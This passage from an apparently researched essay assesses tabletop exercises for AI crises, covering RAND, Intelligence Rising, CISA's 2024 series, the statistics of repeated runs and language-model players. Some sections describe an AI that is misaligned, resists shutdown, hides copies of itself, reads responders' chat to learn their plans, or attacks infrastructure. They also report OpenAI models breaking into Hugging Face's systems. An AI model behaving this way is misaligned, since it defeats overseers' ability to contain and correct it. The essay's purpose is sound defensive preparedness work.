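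Gruetzemacher and colleagues classify Intelligence Rising as primarily a teaching game, the use of games that Parson doubted. Gruetzemacher told Axios that it would be great to help the Trump administration realise that AI development needs some coordination or cooperation. That may be good advice, but an official who disagreed could reply that the designers had built the lesson into the rules, and playing the game could not by itself show who was right.

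The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses exercises to help make predictions. *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, lists war games among its sources, along with trend extrapolation and expert comments. *AI 2027: A Teaching Walkthrough*, a reader's guide, puts the number of tabletop exercises at roughly 25.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took part in one of the group's exercises and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. Each 30-minute round represented a few months of the forecast. Adler played the AI, which turned out to be misaligned, meaning that its goals differed from those its developers intended. It became more capable every round, including at training even stronger systems. The other players therefore faced a live opponent with its own plans, which most AI crisis games lack. Adler recognized that a human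 player's plans are probably all worse than those of a real superintelligence, so a group that beats the AI in the exercise has not shown that it could beat a real one.

Using exercises in a forecast also makes the reasoning circular. The exercises informed the forecast, which then set the pace of AI improvement in Adler's exercise. If the players end up roughly where the forecast does, their result adds little support for it. RAND largely avoids this problem because it does not claim that its scenarios are likely, but the needs its players identify are only as relevant as the scenarios that prompted them.

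### Who answers the questions

People who favour discovery accept that a list of questions is useful only if someone answers them. Smith and colleagues write that the issues point to research the government could do now, and that the capabilities and playbooks are areas for possible investment. But RAND cannot assign the research or pay for the investment.

No finding from RAND's AGI exercises, Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures Project's exercises is publicly known to have changed a government plan, budget or law. This is not conclusive, because governments keep many crisis plans secret, RAND published its first report in the series only in October 2025, and an official who learned something from a game may never mention it. Still, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, so it would be reasonable for RAND to start tracking which of its players'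 requests anyone has taken up.

Intelligence Rising had trouble even reaching the people it was most meant to influence. In March 2025, more than five years into the game's development, Gruetzemacher was still hoping to present it to an audience in Washington.

Having a government as host removes that obstacle but doesn't guarantee a usable result. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a day-long scenario workshop in spring 2025. The overarching finding of the workshop's report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, is that governments must prepare for a full range of AI futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. That is too broad to assign to a department as a task. "Decide by June who may inspect a company's model in an emergency" would be much easier to act on and to check afterwards.

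RAND has also looked for people outside government who could do some of the work. In its Business and Civil Society scenario, players took the roles of business and civil society leaders facing problems caused by AI, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a discussion page about RAND's report on the series. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, June 2026) combined observations from five RAND tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review. It concluded that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time and that business and civil society are well placed to help.

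They recommend steps for specific groups. Companies that develop frontier AI, and the cloud providers that serve them, could set up formal procedures for escalating problems and write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). A smaller firm could begin by making one executive responsible for AI, listing where the firm uses it, and giving staff a way to override it when the consequences are serious. Insurers, investors and large customers could make safety a condition of doing business. Unions and employers could plan for people whose jobs change.

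This is the clearest example of findings from RAND's exercises being put to further use, though so far only in another RAND project. It's also hard to tell what the games contributed. A good consultant might have recommended a responsible executive and an inventory without them, and Cibralic and colleagues attribute their main conclusion to the literature, the interviews and the games together.

The best-known success of this approach comes from scenario planning, a related method in which managers work through several plausible futures. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Royal Dutch Shell, which used it to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. Unlike RAND, Shell could change its own plans in response to the scenarios it studied. An AI company or a ministry therefore has good reason to run discovery exercises itself, or at least to name, before the exercise begins,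 the person who will receive the list.

Some of the questions, probably including whether the first country to build AGI would keep its lead, may have no answer until a crisis arrives. Others can be explored in further exercises. Smith and colleagues propose running the Robot Insurgency scenario again with players who can already analyse and attribute the attack quickly, to see how much this helps them. If the players make the same choices as before, the government might do better to spend its money elsewhere. Smith and colleagues also propose giving players a finished playbook and asking them to find its flaws.

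## The view that exercises are for testing a response plan

In some exercises, unlike most of RAND's, the organisers give players a finished playbook and ask them to find its flaws. They want to know whether people could follow the plan. Those who favour this use argue that a plan nobody has walked through almost certainly contains mistakes, and that a dozen people can find many of them in an afternoon.

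### Mistakes that a discussion can find

Whoever writes a response plan has to guess at much of what other departments would do. The plan may assign a step to someone who lacks the power to carry it out, list a contact who left last year, or rely on records that only an outside supplier can see. A facilitator can find these mistakes mostly by reading out each step and asking the people responsible how they would do it.

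Organisations that don't test their response plan may discover its mistakes during an attack. In a September 2025 advisory, CISA described its response to a break-in at a federal agency that had not tested or exercised its plan. The plan was also out of date, according to Digital Watch's *CISA highlights failures after US agency cyber breach*. Because the plan lacked clear procedures, outside help came late and investigators had only limited access to important security tools. An exercise facilitator could have exposed this problem by asking who would give accounts to an outside team arriving in an hour.

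An exercise would probably not have prevented the break-in. The attackers used a known flaw that the agency had failed to patch, and nobody was continuously reviewing its security alerts. This is a single case, reported by an agency that runs exercises for others, but it shows the kind of delay that a few hours of discussion could remove.

Delays in deciding who may act do more damage as attacks get faster. On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that it had responded to numerous incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that use language models to automate stages of a cyberattack. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security firm Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports a point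 made by Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. Some of that hour probably goes on finding someone senior enough to accept the loss of the system. An organisation can decide in advance who that is, and CISA advised organisations in its warning to name the people who may contain an attack and to exercise their plans regularly.

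A sound plan can also fail if the people it depends on don't know what is in it. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), the after-action report on a large national cyber exercise, found that participants did not understand the federal coordination mechanisms well, although government plans set them out. The participants needed to use the plans, and rewriting them would not necessarily have helped.

### What makes an exercise a test

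A discussion can only test a plan if the players have a written one in front of them. Otherwise they will come up with a sensible response on the spot, and the organisers may mistake it for an established procedure that the night shift could also follow.

The organisers also need a standard for judging whether an answer is good enough. For ordinary cyber incidents, American civilian agencies can use CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which sets out standard procedures for identifying an incident, coordinating the response, fixing the damage, recovering and tracking whether the fixes worked. An agency can check its own plan for missing steps. An AI company has less to compare its plan with and will have to write much of its standard itself. The lines in the table below come from an invented plan for a model that is misbehaving in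 customers' systems.

| Line in the plan | Facilitator's question | Standard | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the model's access | Who can order this on a Sunday? | A named person or deputy can give the order alone | The deputy may not approve anything that costs the company revenue |
| Inform the cloud provider | Whom do you call, and what will they ask you? | Someone at the provider answers at any hour | The plan lists an account manager who works office hours |
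| Preserve the logs | Who holds them, and for how long? | The logs last until investigators can copy them | The provider deletes them after a day |
| Warn other AI companies | What can you tell them tonight? | Lawyers have already approved a short warning | The lawyers would need two days to approve one |

If the players don't know something, such as how long the provider keeps the logs, that counts as a failure for the moment, and somebody has to find out after the exercise. Without a standard, the group might agree that preserving the logs is important and move on.

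Once the company has revised its plan, it needs to repeat the exercise to find out whether the new plan is better, because the changes can create new problems. If the company gives the deputy full authority to suspend the model, for example, it may discover in the next exercise that the deputy doesn't know what suspension would do to a hospital that uses it. The repeat should change the scenario and include some new players, since earlier participants will remember the right answers.

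### CISA's AI exercises in 2024

The clearest example of testing a response plan for AI incidents is a pair of exercises that CISA ran in 2024. The agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which government and companies plan together for cyberattacks, led both. CISA used the exercises first to gather material for a playbook on AI security incidents and then to test a draft.

The first exercise, the four-hour event at Microsoft's site in Virginia, took place on 13 June 2024. CISA's press release lists the government participants as the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Departments of Defense and Justice. The companies included OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Palantir, IBM, Cisco and Scale AI. Several others, such as HiddenLayer, Protect AI and Robust Intelligence, specialise in securing AI systems.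 Anthropic, Google and Meta are not listed, although the release also mentions unnamed "leading technology firms". So many participants could investigate an attack on an AI system, but perhaps few could decide to withdraw a frontier model.

*Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four aims for CISA's series: to explore when participants could share information about an incident involving an AI system, examine how companies would respond to a multi-stage attack, find weaknesses in company and government response plans, and assess what each side needed from the other. These aims go beyond checking a single document, and the June exercise could not have tested the AI playbook because CISA had not yet written it.

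CISA did not disclose the scenario at first but later published it. WaterISAC, a security information-sharing body for water utilities, says in its notice *AI Preparedness/Resilience* that the document has three modules, or stages of the incident, each with its own injects, discussion questions and desired discussion outcomes.

A facilitator can use the list of desired outcomes to compare with what the group decided. But a facilitator who knows the desired answer may lead the players to it and then record a success, so the safest approach is to let the group finish before comparing its answer with the list. WaterISAC encouraged its members to consider using the scenario in their own exercises, which would save a small utility most of the design work. The utility would still need its own plan to test.

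The participants seem to have gained mainly contacts. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, Clayton Romans, who helped lead the JCDC, said the exercise helped CISA work out whom to call at companies during an AI incident, and helped companies work out whom to call in government. Kyle Wilhoit of the security company Palo Alto Networks valued the chance to discuss current threats and speculate about future ones. Most of the companies' other public comments came from CISA's own press release and praised the exercise in general terms, so they are weak evidence that it worked.

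The second exercise, later in 2024, was a plan test in the strict sense, because participants tried out a draft of the playbook. This time they included critical infrastructure operators that were building AI into their own systems. Including them was sensible because a power company, for example, knows what will stop working if the model goes offline, which an AI company may not know even if it can examine the model.

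CISA published the finished *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025, with contributions from about 150 specialists. It explains how companies that develop, supply or use AI can voluntarily share information about incidents, and how sharing can help government and industry work together. During the exercises, CISA had called it the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the published version is mostly about information sharing, and a company would need a separate plan for containing a dangerous model.

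The series comes close to the full cycle of drafting, testing and revising, but outsiders cannot tell how well the test worked. CISA's page for the series has the scenario for the June exercise but not for the second, and it has no after-action report for either, so readers cannot see which gaps the players found in the draft or whether CISA's changes addressed them. The page also lists no third exercise to test the published version. CISA published an after-action report for Cyber Storm IX in the same year, so it could presumably have done something similar for the AI series without revealing companies' secrets.

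### An attack on an AI system or by one

Both exercises concerned cyber incidents involving AI systems. One participating company said the June exercise simulated the compromise of a critical AI system, and Romans said it explored threats CISA was already seeing. Neither exercise addressed loss of control. That was reasonable in 2024, when most security teams had never dealt with an attack on an AI system and had far less reason to expect an attack by one acting outside its developer's control.

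A response that works for an attack on an AI model can be wrong for an attack by one. If a criminal has tampered with a hospital's AI model, engineers can remove the criminal's access and restore a clean copy. If the model itself is the source of the harmful actions, restoring it may start them again. Companies also have less incentive to share information when their own model is the attacker. A company that was attacked can warn others as a victim, but a company whose model attacked someone else is reporting its own failure and may face a lawsuit. A playbook that relies on voluntary sharing will probably work less well in that case.

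OpenAI took part in the June 2024 exercise, and two years later its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It would be unfair to fault the exercise for this, because it rehearsed something else. But an AI company that used the 2024 scenario today would test its plan against only part of the problem. The company could keep the three-module structure and add an inject in which participants learn that the intruder is the company's own model.

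### What happened to the playbook and to CISA

CISA promised regular updates to the playbook but soon lost many of the people who would have written them. In July 2025, a contract with the technology firm ICF expired, and the number of ICF contractors at the JCDC fell from more than 100 to 10, a person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive. The JCDC had few federal employees, and the contractors wrote its memos, arranged its meetings and helped maintain its relations with other agencies.

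In the same month, the Trump administration encouraged CISA in its AI Action Plan to update its incident response playbooks for AI, Cybersecurity Dive reported. So six months after the collaboration playbook came out, the White House still thought the response itself needed work.

CISA as a whole shrank too, losing about a third of its staff by February 2026, and organisations that used to turn to it were looking to industry alliances and outside consultants, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who had left the year before. CISA also did not get early access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, although other agencies did. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder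 for companies to know whom to share threat information with.

That undid much of what Romans had valued in the 2024 exercise. Two years after companies and officials met to learn whom to call, at least some companies no longer knew. Contacts are among the first parts of any plan to go out of date, and an exercise can't keep them current after the people listed have left. A yearly exercise, or even a yearly check of the phone numbers, would at least have revealed the problem.

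CISA's position has since improved somewhat. A June 2026 executive order gave it new duties, including issuing directives to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems and helping agencies and infrastructure operators get AI security tools (Federal News Network, *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive*, 2026). In October, CISA published a strategy that includes modernising its planning and exercises (ExecutiveGov, *CISA Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense*). In November, the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to figures from a congressional hearing that month (MeriTalk, *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*).

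The administration has also been working on a separate information-sharing centre for the AI industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If the centre takes over some of the JCDC's work, the 2024 playbook will need revising so that companies know which body to tell first. New staff and a new centre would be good reasons to hold a third exercise.

### The 2026 call for playbooks and exercises

In July 2026, security researchers Gekker, Steratore and colleagues proposed an agenda for the whole field in *AI Security Priorities*. They call for AI-specific incident response playbooks and for exercises that bring together AI developers and the firms that use their models. They want the playbooks to reflect complex AI supply chains, in which one company may train a model, another host it and a third build it into a product.

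The priorities came from interviews with senior experts and a workshop at which 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the options. Seven more experts judged how difficult each option would be. Response frameworks and playbooks were not in the top ten for importance but ranked third for cost-effectiveness, behind a shared library of security resources and specifications for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The experts apparently saw playbooks as a fairly easy improvement that matters less than, for example, deterring states from stealing models.

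The cost-effectiveness score accounts for how much others are already doing about a problem, so the high ranking suggests that the experts did not think CISA's playbook had solved this one. The panel had only 14 people, though, and a different 14 might have produced a different order. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits and could profit from several of the recommendations, according to the paper's disclosure. The disclosure does not name playbooks among those recommendations, so this conflict is less of a concern here.

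Including the firms that use AI seems wise because many of them are poorly prepared. Gekker and colleagues cite a 2025 World Economic Forum report in which only 37% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them. A bank may be the first to notice that a model is behaving strangely but have no idea whom to tell at the developer. The developer may be able to withdraw the model within minutes without knowing that the bank uses it to approve payments. If each tests its plan alone, both plans may pass. (How well a developer can rehearse its own part is a separate question.)

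The agenda also covers a risk that CISA's series left out. Its fifth most cost-effective priority is to study how an advanced AI system might attack the infrastructure that runs it. Playbook writers could use those studies to design loss-of-control scenarios without waiting for another incident like the one in July 2026.

### When the incident does not match the plan

Practising a plan may teach people to follow it even when they shouldn't. Suppose a company's security plan tells staff to coordinate in the company's chat system, which works well against most burglars and hackers. If the intruder is an AI agent with access to the chat, staff who follow the plan will be telling the agent what they intend to do, and the better they have learned the plan, the sooner they will do this.

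Events can easily fall outside a plan, as CISA found in 2026. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a contractor had put dozens of the agency's internal credentials in a public repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where they stayed for almost six months. The files included administrator credentials for three government cloud servers. CISA publishes incident playbooks for other agencies, but two of its officials admitted in a blog post, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Details Lessons Learned From GitHub Credentials Leak*, that it had none of its own for GitHub or cloud incidents and had to write one early in the response. CISA found no evidence that anyone had used the credentials outside its own environments.

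HSToday's *Lessons from CISA’s Recent Cyber Incident* reports that one lesson CISA drew was to prepare playbooks for "all anticipated needs". This is good advice for common problems such as leaked passwords, but it does not answer the objection, because the most worrying AI incidents may be ones that nobody has anticipated. An organisation that tried to write a playbook for everything would also have more plans than its staff could learn.

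A better reply is that much of a response stays the same whatever the incident. Staff still have to know who can take a system offline, how to preserve evidence and how outsiders can reach them. GitGuardian, the security firm that found the exposed files, asked the news site KrebsOnSecurity for help notifying CISA, which later recognised that it needed clearer ways for outside researchers to report problems. An exercise about a completely different leak could have revealed that weakness if one of its injects had been a warning from an outsider.

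People who have practised together may also find it easier to improvise. Cyber Storm IX's after-action report identified established relationships as key to the response, and these remain useful when the written procedure does not fit the incident. CISA calls for playbooks to be revised after every response, on the assumption that real incidents will differ from the plan.

The objection still applies to exercises that reward players for completing the steps in order. If the scenario always matches the plan, players never have to ask whether the plan applies. Organisers can fix this with at least one inject that makes a step harmful, such as the discovery that the agent is reading the chat. They can then watch how long the players take to notice and whether anyone feels entitled to change course. If the players carry on regardless, the company might need to add a line to its plan letting the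 duty officer depart from it.

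## The view that discussion is a poor substitute for practice

Discussion exercises have drawn sharp criticism from people who run them. Rubel, who chaired the war-gaming department at the US Naval War College, warned in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) that an amateur or a con artist can stage a large, expensive and apparently successful game that is worthless, because the field has no accepted way to tell a sound game from a bad one. Rubel still thought that good games produce useful knowledge. Sceptics go further and would rather spend the time and money on live practice.

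### The designers' assumptions

The designers of an AI exercise have to decide how fast the model copies itself and whether it detects engineers' attempts to stop it, because nobody knows the answers for a future system. If they assume the model can hide copies anywhere, every shutdown fails and the players ask for stronger controls, but if they assume it can't, the existing plan works.

Honest umpires can have the same effect. Rubel explains that in loosely structured games, the organisers may need a certain situation to arise by a certain turn. The umpires then work backwards to decide what must have caused it.

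Rubel's example is a large Naval War College game in 2000, which put commanders on the brink of war. A small group of experts from the organisers' team played the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the experts quickly approved aggressive moves, and the commanders struck first and won decisively. The official conclusion was that computer networks that speed up command are very beneficial. Rubel thought the simulated leadership was too unrealistic for the game to support any such conclusion.

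Designers' beliefs about the world can also determine the type of game they build. In the 1950s, two RAND divisions disagreed about whether international politics was a science that people could predict with numbers or more of an art. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), each division built a game that reflected its approach.

Sponsors add to the problem because many want support for an answer they have already chosen. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, compares their situation with three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The scientists involved thought they knew the answer, were under career pressure and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. An AI safety team that sponsors an exercise while asking for a bigger budget could meet all three conditions, even if its members are honest.

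These criticisms seriously weaken claims about what an AI system would do or who would win, but they apply much less to findings about the players' own organisations. In one homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than expect it to arrive. That was true however unrealistic the invented disaster may have been. Similarly, if players in separate rooms pass orders over a real chat system, researchers can study how the orders travel even though the crisis is imaginary.

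Designers can also vary a doubtful assumption, for example running the game once with a model that resists shutdown and once with a model that doesn't. If the players ask for the same preparations both times, the assumption matters less. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) recommends checking every element of a game, from its objectives to its audience, for ways it could spoil the result.

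### Who plays, and under what strain

A discussion exercise usually involves a dozen or so people, most of whom chose to attend. Organisers also tend to invite the same senior experts repeatedly. Rubel describes a large military organisation that combined the results of many games and gave more weight to points that came up often. An expert with a fixed opinion could turn it into a finding by repeating it at every game.

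The players are also under little strain. Rubel observes that they tend to be more aggressive than they would be in reality, because no lives are at stake, no subordinates are shouting at them and nothing happens after the last turn. In Cold War games, players often left groups of amphibious ships in exposed positions and lost them. In an AI exercise, players might similarly be quick to shut down a profitable model because they won't have to deal with its customers afterward.

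Time pressure is often missing too. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) describes games in which the clock usually stops while the teams decide what to do. Jones, who helped develop this kind of game at RAND in the 1950s, admits that organisers cannot reproduce all the irrelevant messages and noise that would reach real officials.

The best reply to the objection about small numbers comes from Thomas Schelling, who argued about crisis games with Jones and Robert Levine in drafts circulated inside RAND in 1964. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) recounts the exchange. Schelling compared the problem to a face hidden in a picture. The person who drew the face cannot tell how hard it is to see and has to show the picture to somebody else. Similarly, if one competent engineer fails to notice that cutting the network also disables the alarm, the designers don't need a representative sample to know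 that people can miss it.

A company exercising its own staff can easily avoid self-selection by using the duty roster to decide who plays. Stress is harder to add. Organisers can run a clock and interrupt the players with phone calls, but Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020) point out in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* that tabletop exercises are usually low-pressure by design, to help people learn.

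### Talking about a shutdown

A team can agree in a meeting to shut down a model and then find that the necessary password has expired or that a forgotten copy is still running. Jones defends discussion games in general but concedes that they are a poor way to study how particular equipment performs or to compare staff procedures, and that they cannot accurately show how long a large organisation takes to advise its leaders. Skryabina and colleagues report that practising a response under pressure has revealed many errors that discussions and normal work had missed.

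The sceptics are right that only a live drill, such as a tested rollback, can settle whether a shutdown works. But live drills take more time and money, so organisations run them less often. English hospitals have to test their emergency communications every six months and hold a tabletop exercise every year, but they need a major live exercise only every three years. Staff come and go in the meantime, and a yearly discussion at least tells new staff what they would have to do under the plan. A mistake during a drill on a working AI service could also cut off real customers, a risk that a hospital exercise with mock casualties does not carry.

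### What studies have measured

If discussion were nearly as good as practice, its effects should be detectable in later performance, but few researchers have looked for them. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, found that public health exercises had been formally evaluated inconsistently, with little research on whether the results support the conclusions people draw from them. Skryabina and colleagues found growing evidence of benefits immediately after exercises, but little evidence about their effect on responses to real emergencies.

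The clearest figures come from *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* (Schumacher, Senhaji and colleagues, 2022), which studied four Swiss hospital pharmacies. Each pharmacy responded in real time to an imaginary road accident and, 4 to 14 months later, to an imaginary terrorist attack. Four assessors checked whether staff completed each expected action and scored how well they did it. Only pharmacy D had a written disaster plan at the start, and it had also held a tabletop exercise.

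| Pharmacy | Expected actions completed (first, then second exercise) | Average quality out of 5 | Minutes to gather the crisis team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62%, then 75% | 2.7, then 3.4 | 50, then 5 |
| B | 66%, then 83% | 2.8, then 3.5 | Never gathered, then 4 |
| C | 76%, then 91% | 3.3, then 3.7 | 15, then 5 |
| D (plan and earlier tabletop) | 71%, then 85% | 3.3, then 3.7 | 5, then 5 |

On average, the share of expected actions completed rose from 69% to 84%, a gain that chance alone would rarely produce (p < 0.005). Pharmacy D offers the closest comparison between discussion and practice. On its first attempt, it gathered its crisis team faster than any of the others, but it completed only slightly more of the expected actions than the others' average of 68%. It then gained 14 percentage points after one live exercise, about as much as the pharmacies that had started without a plan.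 Planning and discussion may therefore have helped the team gather sooner without helping the staff complete many more of the expected actions.

One pharmacy is weak evidence for that conclusion, and the study has other weaknesses. It had no control group that skipped the first exercise, and the second scenario may have been easier. The assessors included each pharmacy's own chief. Pharmacies A, B and C also wrote disaster plans between the two exercises, so their gains reflect planning as well as practice.

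Skryabina and colleagues studied whether exercises had helped health staff respond to a real emergency. In March 2017, 108 health staff in Manchester held a tabletop exercise to test a new plan for distributing mass casualties between hospitals. A week later, health services used the plan in a real-time exercise that simulated an attack on the city's airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed medical treatment. The researchers later received 86 survey responses, 79 of them from people who had responded to the Manchester bombing, and interviewed 21 people. Staff who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared than those who hadn't, and said the exercises had improved coordination and made them more confident in their roles.

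Skryabina and colleagues call this strong objective evidence, which seems too generous because the main measures were participants' own opinions. The tabletop players were mostly commanders, who might have felt better prepared anyway. Because the discussion and the live exercise took place a week apart and used the same plan, nobody can tell how much the discussion contributed.

Cybersecurity seems to have no comparable study. *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain* (Hays and White, 2024) proposes a preparedness score for security teams, but builds it from measures such as skills, knowledge and team cohesion and illustrates it with made-up numbers. A team could score well without ever having contained an attack. The claim that discussion improves the response to a real AI incident therefore rests on an analogy with medicine, where the evidence is already weak.

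### When a scenario is too convincing

In 1964, Levine worried that a game makes one plausible future feel more real than the futures nobody has played, so players come to think it probable. Levine also expected people to treat a game's result as a confirmed policy conclusion whenever its wording allowed them to. An AI company that rehearses the theft of its model every year might spend its whole security budget on preventing theft and never consider how it would respond if the model itself caused an incident. Players who defeat an imaginary AI may also overestimate how prepared they are.

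Weuve and colleagues acknowledge that a game can meet all its objectives and still have harmful side effects. Rubel calls the worst results of war games "valid-looking garbage". A polished report on an AI crisis exercise could easily fit that description if its readers never learn which events the designers invented.

Jones replied to Levine that a game could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. That would be imperfect, but Jones could think of worse ways to plan, such as refighting the last war. This seems right for AI, because an organisation that avoids invented scenarios will probably prepare for the most recent real incident instead, which in late 2026 would mean another break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Varying the kind of incident from one exercise to the next, and including some that look unlikely, protects against fixation better than avoiding invented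 scenarios does.

A vivid game may also fail to persuade anyone. According to the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play*, war games about Vietnam in 1964 were very realistic and had top players, and the US secretary of defense was briefed on them, yet they had very little influence on President Johnson's decisions. This suggests that leaders may ignore good warnings as well as bad ones.

### How much repeated runs can prove

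Organisers often answer doubts about a single game by running it again. Suppose they run it with n groups, and every group hesitates to shut down the model. If the runs are independent and p is the true share of such groups that would hesitate, the chance that all n hesitate is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a 95% one-sided lower bound on p of 0.05^(1/n). If p were any lower, all n groups would hesitate less than 5% of the time.

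| Independent runs, all with the same reaction | Lower bound on the reaction's true frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 43 | 93% |

If the groups in four runs all react the same way, the share of all groups that would do so could still be slightly under half. If one of the four reacts differently, that lower bound drops to about 25%. The findings on AI races from Intelligence Rising draw on 43 games, which would be much stronger evidence if the games were independent.

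Exercise runs in a series are rarely independent. They usually share a scenario, and if its briefing describes the shutdown procedure as untested, every group may hesitate for that reason. Forty-three runs would then show the effect of one sentence, and as evidence about how people react to AI crises in general, they would count as a single observation, with a lower bound of 5% on the rate of hesitation. A facilitator who asks "Are you sure?" whenever someone proposes a shutdown could have the same effect. Players from the same few institutions have often read the same papers, and some may have heard about earlier runs from colleagues.

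The runs in most series are probably only partly independent. Survey statisticians use a rough correction that divides the number of runs, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between runs. If r is 0.2, a modest value chosen only for illustration, 43 runs count as about 4.6 independent ones, and the lower bound falls from 93% to about 52%.

Changing the players doesn't fully solve this. Jones points out that repeat players learn from one game to the next, while new players bring different approaches that make mechanical comparison impossible. Jones still thinks comparing games is useful if knowledgeable players check afterwards whether a repeated effect would matter in real life. A repeated result is particularly interesting when nobody expected it.

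Rubel is more cautious and asks readers to imagine two games in which several ships of the same new type sink. The ship looks vulnerable, but only one of the games was designed to examine it. The other was about command and control, so its umpires focused on how players handled reports and had less reason to represent the ship's defences accurately.

Repeated runs of an exercise provide stronger evidence if organisers change the scenario and the facilitator as well as the players, and report the groups that reacted differently. Even then, the calculation only estimates how often people react a certain way during a game. A group that hesitates over imaginary customers might behave differently with real ones.

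### Language models as players

Running more exercises with people would take a lot of money and time. Hays and White put the usual price of a security tabletop exercise from an outside firm at $30,000 to $50,000, and CISA's guidance suggests at least three months of planning. Hays and White propose that language models run "micro-tabletops", in which a single engineer might practise every week on the system they look after. People would still make the decisions in these exercises, but models can also replace the players.

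Snow Globe, a system from IQT Labs, uses large language models to run open-ended wargames. (IQT, or In-Q-Tel, is a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies.) *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes how one model-driven agent moderates while others play, each with a written description of its character. The players state their plans, and the moderator turns them into a story of what happened next. The designers found that adding the instruction "Include unexpected consequences" could produce surprises outside the players' control. In one test, a single simulated player worked through a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in less than a minute, while a small group of people might need 20 minutes or more.

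Hogan and Brennen also simulated a crisis between two fictional countries, 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in one run when both leaders were doves, in four when one was a hawk and in 14 when both were hawks. Hogan and Brennen rightly caution against trusting the raw probabilities. Their instructions told the hawks to pursue their goals even if it meant starting a war, which largely determined the result.

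The arithmetic of repeated runs works almost perfectly here because random variation makes each run a fresh draw from one model with one set of instructions. If a thousand runs all produced the same reaction, the lower bound on how often that model reacts that way under those instructions would be 99.7%. Another model might react differently. Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues (2025), in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, report that responses from a small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards diplomacy even when this didn't suit the character it was playing. The larger GPT-3.5 did this less. Assistants that the team had tailored to individual players were also surprisingly alike.

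Brennan and colleagues used the system more cautiously in April 2025, when six people played a geopolitical game with AI assistants. Three-quarters of survey respondents said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Probably only four people responded, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number. Still, suggestions like these could help in exercises like RAND's, where players might otherwise just choose from the list they receive.

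Models can also supply the live opponent that most AI crisis games lack. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute had 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries play against ChatGPT 4.0, which took the part of Russia. Wolfe (2026) reports in *Playing the Adversary* that the game began with a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged media footage that showed Norway as the aggressor. These moves split the allies, as a good opponent's should, between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

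Russia specialists who reviewed the game found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted disproportionately, partly because its instructions penalised escalation. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland. Newer models would probably make fewer factual mistakes, but the main difficulty would still be checking whether the simulated Russia behaves like the real one, a problem Wolfe acknowledges. There was also only one game, with no human team playing Russia for comparison, so it can't show whether the model did better or worse than a person would have.

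When a language model plays a misbehaving AI system in an exercise, what it writes is weak evidence of what that model, or any other, would do with real access to a company's computers. A model could still surprise the other players, and human players may not be clever enough for the role.

Ellison and Shepherd (2024) argue in *Might Wargaming be Another Instance* that AI can only play a supporting role as long as the main purpose of a game is to assess or improve human decisions. They add that consistent choices don't prove that a game is valid, since players can reach the same choice by quite different reasoning. An exercise played by models can't show that the real duty executive is afraid to wake the chief executive, and it doesn't help staff get to know their counterparts at the cloud provider. An AI company could still run its scenario a few hundred times with machine players to find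 turns of events that the facilitator hasn't prepared for, and then run it with its own night shift.

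## Whether a discussion exercise can rehearse an AI company's response

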